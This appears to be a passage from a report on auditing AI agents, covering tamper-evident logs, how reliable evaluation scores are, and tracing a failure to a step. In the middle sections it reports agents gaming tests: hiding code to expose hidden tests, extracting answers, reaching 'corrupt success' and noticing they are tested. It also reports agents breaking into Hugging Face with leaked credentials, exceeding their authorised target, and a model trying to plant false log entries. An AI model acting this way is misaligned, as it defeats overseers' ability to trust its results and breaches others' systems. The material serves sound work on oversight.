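An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, the operator supplies the record and two hashes, F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result matches the tree head the auditor already holds, record 3 is in the log, unaltered and in its proper place.

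An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain of the same length, the auditor would need every entry after the one being checked. Even if each entry were only a 32-byte hash of a fuller record, that would come to about 17 megabytes on average.

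A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records to the log. Suppose an auditor saved the tree head when the log had four records, and it now has eight. The new tree head is the hash of the old one joined to a single hash that covers records 5 to 8. The operator supplies that hash, and the auditor combines it with the saved tree head and checks that the result equals the new tree head. If someone had altered record 2 since then, the operator would have to find a false hash that still gave the right result, which is practically impossible. Most log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof remains short.

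### Tree heads, witnesses and Certificate Transparency

The operator signs each tree head together with the number of entries and the time, so an auditor can use the signatures to prove misconduct to other people. For example, if the operator has signed two different tree heads for a log of 5,000 entries, it has kept two versions of the log.

An operator could give a regulator a log without the second payment to the cleaning company and give the finance department one that includes it, and each log would pass every test by itself. The two readers would discover the difference only by comparing tree heads. In Crosby and Wallach's design, everyone who adds an entry therefore passes the signed tree head they receive to independent auditors, who compare the tree heads. The operator can instead publish each tree head where everyone will see the same one.

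A witness is an outside party that makes this comparison routinely. It asks for a consistency proof between each new tree head and the last one it saw, and adds its own signature if the proof succeeds. The proof contains only hashes, so the witness does not need to read the company's records. But Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering will go undetected if nobody ever examines the log.

Certificate Transparency applies these methods to the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached, for example, a bank's real website. An impostor with a fraudulent certificate could pose as the bank, so issuers submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects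 billions of certificates, and developers have adapted its tree structure for encryption keys and software packages.

Certificate Transparency also gives issuers a reason to log everything, because the main browsers reject certificates that lack the signed promise. Agents' actions usually have no such safeguard. A payment, for example, goes through whether or not anyone recorded it. A company could add this safeguard by having its payment system accept only requests that come with a receipt from the log. Because agents' records, unlike certificates, are mostly confidential, the company would publish the tree heads and keep the entries private.

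### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that combines most of these methods for agents. The software intercepts each tool call and records the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

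The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It hashes each batch's tree head with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch is noticeable. The final 32-byte hash goes onto a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. The company stores the event contents encrypted and can give an auditor the keys to three events without exposing the rest.

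In the threat model, an intruder takes over the agent's machine and tries to edit, delete or reorder earlier events, or to show different histories to different people. At least one record, such as the published hashes or a copy of the log on another machine, must remain out of the intruder's reach. Like Schneier and Kelsey, Bindschaedler and colleagues make no guarantees about entries written after the break-in.

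They tested the system by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. An ordinary log revealed none of the changes. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those to the last event, because there was no later event to check it against. Merkle trees also detected changes to the last event, but only the published hashes exposed two conflicting histories. The simulated intruder evidently did not recalculate the later hashes, since the chain alone would then have revealed no edits. Against an intruder who did, a company would have to rely on the published hashes or on copies kept elsewhere.

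Such a log takes little time, storage or money to keep. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the earlier example company put its 1.5 million daily records in one such log, it would need roughly ten minutes of computing time and 770 megabytes of storage a day, and would pay about $34 a day to publish the hashes on the cheaper network. These figures are rough because blockchain fees fluctuate and the measurements come mainly from artificial workloads, with a check on 38 events from real runs.

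A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They think a blockchain is mainly justified for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. They did not test a blockchain against simpler ways of publishing a hash, such as a trusted time-stamping service.

The system has other limits. If the company loses the events themselves, the published hash proves only that some log existed. A company can also delay publication, and recent events can be rewritten until the hash is published. The designers explicitly do not promise completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no event to protect. They suggest that special hardware that can prove which program it is running could make a bypass harder, but they have not built this.

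### Why an intact log can still be wrong

A log entry can be false when it is written and still pass an integrity check. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to aider, another programming harness, and then making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain correctly verified all 28 records, because nobody had changed them after they were written.

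Careful reading does not reliably reveal alterations either. The same team altered one item in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to judge whether each copy was genuine. Three people read each record, and the majority flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. One model flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals, so its flags were weak evidence of alteration.

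Zhao gives a short proof that signatures can't reveal an omission from a log. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In a second scenario, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any tree head a witness holds are identical in both scenarios. A reader with only that log can't tell which scenario happened, and so can't conclude that every email had permission.

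In Zhao's invented case, the firm's mail gateway reveals such a gap. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the gateway's log lists four. The gateway's log proves that the fourth email went out, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the agent's log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

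### Finding what is missing

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry if the system numbers events before logging them. If a gateway numbers requests as they arrive and the log jumps from 4,811 to 4,813, one entry is missing. But if the harness numbers entries as it writes them, an event it never writes leaves no gap in the sequence.

A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder makes at fixed intervals, say once a minute, even when no agent is working. It helps a reader tell a quiet night from a broken recorder. If the heartbeats stop at 02:14, the company knows when its records became unreliable. A heartbeat can also send the latest hash and entry count to an outside party, which limits how much of the log anyone can later rewrite. But a recorder can send every heartbeat on time and still miss events. Sharif's draft instead requires an agent to record the gap when it resumes after a crash,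 so an agent that never resumes will leave no such record.

A reader can find omissions and inventions in a log by comparing it with a record kept by someone else. Dai and colleagues built a second recorder outside the harness for this. It logs all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two records. Anything that appears only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was invented or altered.

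This comparison exposed all 28 false records that aider's hash chain had verified. The researchers then fixed their rules before testing the method on 84 runs with a model from another company, where it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. In an earlier test, partly on record formats for which their rules were less complete, the program found 109 of 115 alterations but at first also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Further exceptions for harmless differences reduced those false alarms to one. A company that adopts such a check should therefore expect to spend some time adjusting it to its own harness.

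The team also had a model try to add false statements that the comparison would miss. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, all of one kind. A stricter version of the check stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but raised a few false alarms. All these results come from short programming tasks in the researchers' own test environment, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on an agent that runs for days across many business systems.

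An outside log of model traffic can also contain false information if the harness sends the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. The separate log of processes exposed all 11 cases because it showed that the tests had failed.

The second recorder also needs protection from the people who run it. Some model providers keep their own records of requests and replies, so a company that buys access to a model may already have an outside copy of part of the evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. A company that runs a model on its own machines has no such copy. Business partners can also compare their logs, though many do so only after something has gone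 wrong.

Zhao recommends naming a second party or system to record each type of consequential action, and routinely comparing the two records. To limit the loss of privacy, the second record should contain only the details needed for the comparison. The bank already keeps a second record of payments, but the company may have to set up a gateway to record changes to an internal database.

Even with two records, disproving a claim is much easier than supporting it. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every payment its agents made in March. One payment without an approval disproves the claim, if the approvals log is complete. To support the claim, the company must show that it has found every payment and that each had an approval. If it has lost the approvals log for one afternoon, an auditor can't tell whether anyone approved that afternoon's payments. Zhao would have the auditor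 leave the question open, name the missing log, and report its loss as a failure of record-keeping.

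## When can an evaluation result be relied on?

An evaluation result, like a log, can mislead even if nobody has altered it. The invoice agent was credited with catching 19 of the 20 fraudulent invoices in its test. That score is evidence that the agent can detect fraud only if it had to recognise fraud to pass, and if it actually caught the invoices it was credited with catching.

The first condition is that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the test makes that ability necessary for success. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) introduces the term protocol validity for this condition. Suppose the staff who wrote the test's fraudulent emails gave every fraudster a free webmail address. An agent could then pass by referring all webmail senders to a colleague, but it would miss a fraudster who had taken over a supplier's real account.

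The second condition concerns the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a run passed. A grader that searches the agent's last message for the word "referred" would pass an agent that wrote the word and then paid the fraudster. A better grader would check whether the invoice reached the staff's queue. Even that grader would pass an agent that referred all 200 invoices, so the test also needs a scoring rule for the 180 honest ones. Graders also sometimes fail runs that succeeded.

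### Two audits of coding tests

The best-documented failures come from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair that passes hidden tests taken from the original human repair. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 older problems to remove the flawed ones.

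OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws remained in the benchmark. The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests covered the three faults that the original programmer had fixed together.

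The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. Because OpenAI started from the model's failures, its engineers were likely to find tests that reject correct solutions but not tests that accept incorrect ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 doubtful tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each of the doubtful tasks, and this review classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers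 gave this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, which would leave about 512 sound ones. A model with an 80.3% pass rate passed 587 tasks, so on that estimate at least 75 of the tasks it passed were broken. It may have passed them because the tests were lax, or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required, so those passes are poor evidence of programming skill.

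Some evaluation tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and that the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Until a model solves one of the 198, no score can exceed 78%, and nobody can tell whether a failure on them is due to a weak agent or a faulty task.

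Unsolvable tasks also affect what agents do. The 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, and the agents' search for other ways to get the answers ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. An organisation can use unsolvable tasks to test whether an agent stops when it should. OpenAI built such a test after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it was given difficult or impossible tasks and ran without production safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

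### How to score a cheating agent

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR calculates this by setting a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

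GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

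| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's usual rule measures what the model achieves by permitted means, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success comes closer to measuring how well the model can obtain a pass. Discarding the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

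METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating occurs in more than one model and more than one test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* audited 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks. It found evidence of cheating and of weaknesses such as exposed answers in 67% of traces in the Frontier Science benchmark and 67% of tasks in the AutoLab benchmark.

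A pass can be worthless even if nobody can show that the agent cheated. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls such a pass "unearned", a category that also includes proven cheating. It classifies an unearned pass as cheating only if there is direct evidence of a mechanism, of intent (unless the act was deceptive in itself), and of a real or intended effect on the grade. The researchers used a language model to judge 3,810 passing runs and checked the method against 39 runs that two of them had labelled by hand, which is a small sample for such a subtle judgement. The distinction is useful to a company because an unearned pass should not count towards the score, whatever the agent intended, but deliberate deception is also a reason to reconsider the agent's permissions.

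### The harness is part of what the test measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores also used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, since the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both harnesses used the maximum setting. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

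An earlier experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), helps to explain why. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support the same conclusion.

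People easily lose track of this difference when they repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the improvement between the models.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. A company that deploys an agent needs a third result, from its own harness with its own tools and instructions.

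The harness affects a model's conduct as well as its skill. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions its customers use. A test with a bare harness may therefore overstate the risk to customers, while a test with the full harness is equally poor evidence about an internal experiment that runs without those safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an experiment of this kind.

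### Contamination and test awareness

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or answers of a later test. It is hard to avoid with SWE-benchVerified because the problems and the original repairs are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they could recall. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems.

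Contamination can also hide a faulty grader. In one problem, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training on the published notes for a later version of the software. A capable programmer who had not seen those notes would probably have failed. As more answers enter the training data, models start to pass broken tasks, and scores rise without any improvement in skill.

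OpenAI recommends that benchmark authors write tasks privately, protect published ones with passwords, and include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the tasks and remove them from training data. A company's own test invoices are less likely to end up in training data, but the agent may still find the answers if staff keep them in a folder it can search. An agent with memory may also remember an invoice from last month's test.

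A result may also be unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real work. Receiving 20 invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd", for example, would strongly suggest to an agent that it is in a test. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol displayed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". This is evidence that the model noticed features of the tests, but it doesn't show how much its behaviour changed as a result.

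GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly overtly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may be more trustworthy, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. A company can at least make its tests resemble real work, for instance by inserting altered copies of old invoices into the normal queue with the payment step disabled, and then compare the results with a sample of live runs.

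### What transcripts reveal

A score reduces a run to a pass or a fail, but the transcript may contain thousands of actions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) systematically compared scores with transcripts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They used a language model to help read the transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

Researchers examining transcripts from one evaluation project found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites another finding from the same project, that some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. The transcripts also revealed a fault in one benchmark, which told agents not to guess,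 so some models withheld correct answers that they had found but were unsure of. In an airline customer-service benchmark, one harness had given its agents examples taken from the test, so the team withdrew all of that harness's results.

Even this careful project made mistakes that its transcript reviews missed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated the project's published results from the stored records. In the published results for the airline benchmark, a general-purpose harness scored 13 percentage points lower than one written for the benchmark, across nine models and 41 tasks. A reader would conclude that general-purpose agents are worse at this work.

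The gap between the two harnesses came from the grader, which ran only when a conversation ended in a recognised way. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering the grader. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the other harness. The software stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

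That correction needs careful interpretation, because most of the gain came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes any such run that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. On tasks that required a change to the database, the general-purpose harness's score rose by less, from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in each of the 23 runs behind that rise, so the leaderboard had listed real successes as failures.

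The stored records also contained errors. To calculate the correct end state, the grader replayed the reference solution through the same software the agent had used, and that software added the grader's actions to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the list was complete and correct even though the agent had made no tool calls. Cost figures were exactly double the correct amount in 70 of 134 runs because the software counted the same model call at two levels of the trace. The maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website, but left the old numbers in place.

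Transcripts can also show that an agent reached the right result in a forbidden way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who call this "corrupt success" and found it in 27% to 78% of reported successes. In the invoice example, a grader that checks only the final database would pass an agent that changed a supplier's bank details correctly but skipped the required telephone call.

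Language models make it practical to read large numbers of transcripts, and there is some evidence that they do it well. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes PostTrainBench, in which a model acting as judge raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports running its own check on 90 PostTrainBench runs and comparing the results with the rulings of PostTrainBench's auditors. The check caught 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. The record of the eleventh run did not include the script that prepared the training data, so no reader of the record could have caught the cheating.

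### What to store with a score

Liu could find the leaderboard's errors because its maintainers had published the raw records and the grading rules. Without those, an outsider would have had only two percentages and no reason to doubt them. For someone else to check a score, an organisation needs to keep the following.

| Item | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | Every description, input, answer and scoring criterion, as used | Someone corrects a task, and old and new scores no longer measure the same thing |
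| Model snapshot | The exact version requested and the one that answered | The provider replaces the model under the same name |
| Harness | Code, instructions, tools, memory settings and permissions | A reader credits the model with a gain that came from the harness |
| Budget | Limits on time, steps, tokens and money, and the hardware | An agent that ran out of time looks like one that lacked the ability |
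| Exclusions | Every discarded or ungraded run, with the reason | Ungraded runs count as failures, or awkward ones disappear |
| Grader code | The version, settings and any human instructions | A corrected grader changes the ranking |
| Transcripts | All runs, including failures, with the author of each entry | Nobody can detect cheating, or separate the agent's actions from the grader's |

A model's name does not reliably identify the model being used. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind an address without notice, and that services reselling access could supply differently compressed versions of a model under the same name. If a provider offers dated versions, the company should request one. Otherwise it should at least record the date and whatever version the provider reports.

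Re-scoring old transcripts with an improved grader avoids running the agents again, but Liu found that it can introduce new errors in τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark. A well-documented correction moved one model from ninth place to joint fifth. In four other files, the software failed to recognise an agent's name and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores dropped by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them as normal results. The safest practice is to keep the original scores, publish the new ones beside them, and list every run whose result changed.

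A complete record also lets a second team attempt the same measurement. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4 to check its own set-up before testing other models. It also documented the hardware and resources it used. Reproduction confirms that two teams measured the same thing, but it does not establish that the tasks are sound, as the later audit of SWE-bench Pro shows.

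### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose the tasks and the grader are sound, and an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. How often might it still fail in use? Let p be the probability that any one run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

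(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%. The company in the earlier example has 1,000 agents that together handle 50,000 tasks a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean 500 failures a day. The test does not predict that many, but it cannot rule them out. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need 150,000 clean runs.

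Small tests provide very little information about rare failures. The invoice agent missed one of 20 fraudulent invoices, so the finance department's best estimate of its miss rate was 5%, but the upper bound was about 22%. Even if the agent had caught all 20, the upper bound would have been about 14%. Astra's 0% in the test of staying within scope also needs caution, because a score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3% after 100 runs, or 0.3% after 1,000.

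The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader detects only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 2% rather than 1%. The calculation applies only to work that resembles the test, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who changes tactics.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. A company may reach 300 runs by testing the agent on 30 invoices ten times each. If the agent always handles the same invoice the same way, the repetitions add no information, and the upper bound is about 10%. If repeated runs vary somewhat, the bound is between 1% and 10%.

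Shared tools create a less obvious dependence between failures. For example, every agent might check suppliers against one database, which returns out-of-date bank details on one day in a hundred. If the company makes all 300 test runs in one afternoon, it will probably see no failures, because it has observed the database on only one day. The average failure rate may still be 1%, but there will be no failures for months and then perhaps 50,000 in a single day, rather than 500 every day. Testing on different days would help, as would deliberately feeding the agents wrong data.

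Agents can also influence one another directly. In the tests that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for a service that supplies software packages. Agents used that service to leave messages for agents in other runs. One found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for others to use. After that, success in one run depended partly on work done in another, so 300 runs could no longer count as 300 separate trials. But a company that tests each agent alone can miss faults in how agents work together. The accounts agent and the payment agent that paid invoice 8841 twice might each have passed every individual test, because the fault lay in what one told the other.

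### Which changes call for a new test

An organisation needs a new evaluation when something changes that could alter what the agent does or what harm it can cause:

- the model, including a replacement that the provider did not announce;
- the harness, including a new instruction or tool;
- the agent's permissions, even if its behaviour stays the same, because a mistake may now cost more;
- the work, for example when an agent that handled British invoices starts to receive German ones;
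- other agents and systems on which it relies.

These tests can vary in size. For a small change of wording, the company might run 50 standard tasks overnight, which would catch a serious fault but not a rare one. It should repeat the full evaluation when it replaces the model or lets the agent make payments. Providers sometimes change models without announcing it, so it also makes sense to run a small fixed set of tasks every week, even when the company has changed nothing.

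Sometimes the organisation cannot avoid a change. Suppose a provider announces that it will withdraw the invoice agent's model on 30 June. From 1 July, the evaluation and the finance director's approval refer to a model that nobody can run. The company cannot return to the old version if the new one performs poorly, and it cannot repeat the old test to settle a dispute. While both models are still available, the company should run them on the same tasks in the same harness and score the results with the same version of the grader.

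The comparison may not settle which model is more reliable. If the old model had no failures in 300 runs and the new one had three in 300, all three failures would fall on the new model one time in eight even if the two were equally reliable. The company would need more runs, or a close reading of the three transcripts, to decide whether the new model is worse.

Old tasks may also fail to reveal new behaviour. A weaker model may have given up when a tool was unavailable, while a more persistent one looks for a workaround. OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the message board the harder the task was and the longer they worked on it. The test for a replacement should include blocked tools and impossible requests, even if the old model never caused trouble with them. If the new model has not passed by 30 June, the company needs a plan for staff to process the invoices themselves.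 Without one, it will in effect approve the new agent just because the provider's deadline has arrived.

### One status for the whole organisation

A company with a thousand agents may hold tens of thousands of test results, more than its board will read. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes combining them into one continuously updated status. An organisation starts with a claim it wants to support and divides it into objectives, risks and tests. Each test produces a stream of pass-or-fail results, and its score is the share of passes. The software multiplies each score by a weight, adds the weighted scores to get a score for the risk or objective above, and compares that with a threshold. It repeats this up to the original claim, and then across systems to the whole organisation. The final status is red, amber or green.

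The worked example describes a fictional firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. The board claims that the two systems "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". The calculation has seven tests in two branches.

| Branch and weight | Tests, with scores and weights | Branch score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, 0.60 | File labels 0.78 (0.35); data-loss rules 0.85 (0.35); logging 0.95 (0.20); control of other AI apps 0.90 (0.10) | 0.85 | 0.80: passed |
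| User interaction, 0.40 | Simulated attacks 0.70 (0.50); live protection 0.80 (0.30); access control 0.90 (0.20) | 0.77 | 0.80: failed |

The overall score is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77, or 81.8%, which is above the board's 80% threshold, so the status is "Green with Exceptions". Yet the simulated attackers gave the agent hostile instructions in three of ten attempts. The board's claim covered both data protection and resistance to attack, and the second part failed.

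The weighted average causes this, because good file labels can make up for poor defences. With the other six scores unchanged, attackers could succeed in 39 of 100 attempts and the overall status would still be green. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can mask local failures, but say the software checks each branch separately, records every failure as an exception and requires someone to fix it. That is a safeguard if the board reads the exceptions, but a single status is meant to save the board from reading the details.

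Elsewhere in the same work, they applied a stricter rule when comparing 13 existing audit frameworks with their own: strength in one area could not offset weakness in another. The same rule would suit the status itself, which could then be green only if every essential part of the claim passed.

Success-or-fail results also omit information a board would want. If three of ten attacks succeed, the score is 0.70, the same as if 3,000 of 10,000 had succeeded, but the smaller test is compatible with a true attack success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A failure that exposes one harmless file counts as much as one that exposes the payroll. There is also no category for "not tested", and the airline benchmark shows how misleading a score can be when software stores ungraded runs as failures.

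The test meant to confirm that the log captured every event gave a score of 0.95. If one event in twenty was missing, any other result that depends on the log is less reliable, so it makes little sense to average the logging score with those results. Lupo and colleagues place the integrity of the evidence outside their framework and assume that others will verify it.

The framework's most useful part is the chain from a board's claim down to named tests and thresholds. With it, managers have to decide in advance what would count as failure, and an auditor can trace a green status back to the evidence. An organisation could keep that chain but replace the single colour given to the board with a short list showing which essential claims have failed, which have not been tested since the model last changed, and how many test runs the result for each of the others is based on.

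## Does a trace show why an agent acted?

A reader of the trace of invoice 8841 could draw three conclusions: that the company paid the cleaning company twice, that the payment agent's report of a failure led to the second payment, and that the agent wrote "Payment failed" because it mistook a timeout for a refusal. The first concerns events, so a complete and accurate record is enough to support it. The second is also a claim about what would have happened if the agent had reported the timeout correctly, and a log doesn't record events that never happened. The third concerns why the model wrote what it did. Even proof that a correct report would have prevented the second payment wouldn't establish this, because the model could have written the same false report for another reason, such as an instruction to describe every unconfirmed payment as failed.

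### Finding the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step that caused a failure by means of an imagined correction. Take a failed run τ and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. Everything before that step stays the same, and later actions adjust to the change. Write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. The mistake was decisive if

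Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ′ is the corrected run.

Several mistakes in one run can meet this definition. The company would probably have avoided the second payment if the payment agent had reported the timeout as a timeout, or if it had reused request number K1 when it retried. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake, which here is the misreported timeout. Their rule gives each failure a single answer, which is necessary for testing attribution methods, but it doesn't show that the earliest mistake mattered most.

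Their dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the responsible agent and step. This took them 84 hours, almost half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to identify the responsible agent and step in each failure.

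The best method for identifying which agent made the decisive mistake gave the model the whole log at once. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guesses. The best method for identifying the step showed the model one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, hardly better than the 12% or so expected from chance. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. They were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In one system, every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake, despite many errors about individual runs.

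The *TRAIL* dataset (2025) also sorts the errors in a trace by type, such as planning or execution failures, because developers need to know what kind of mistake to fix as well as where it happened.

The models in the Who&When study are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But later research casts doubt on the labels used to score them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that a program that always picked the last step as the cause of failure would match 67% to 96% of the labels in existing test sets. The same program did little better than chance on failures where researchers could confirm the decisive step by rerunning the agent.

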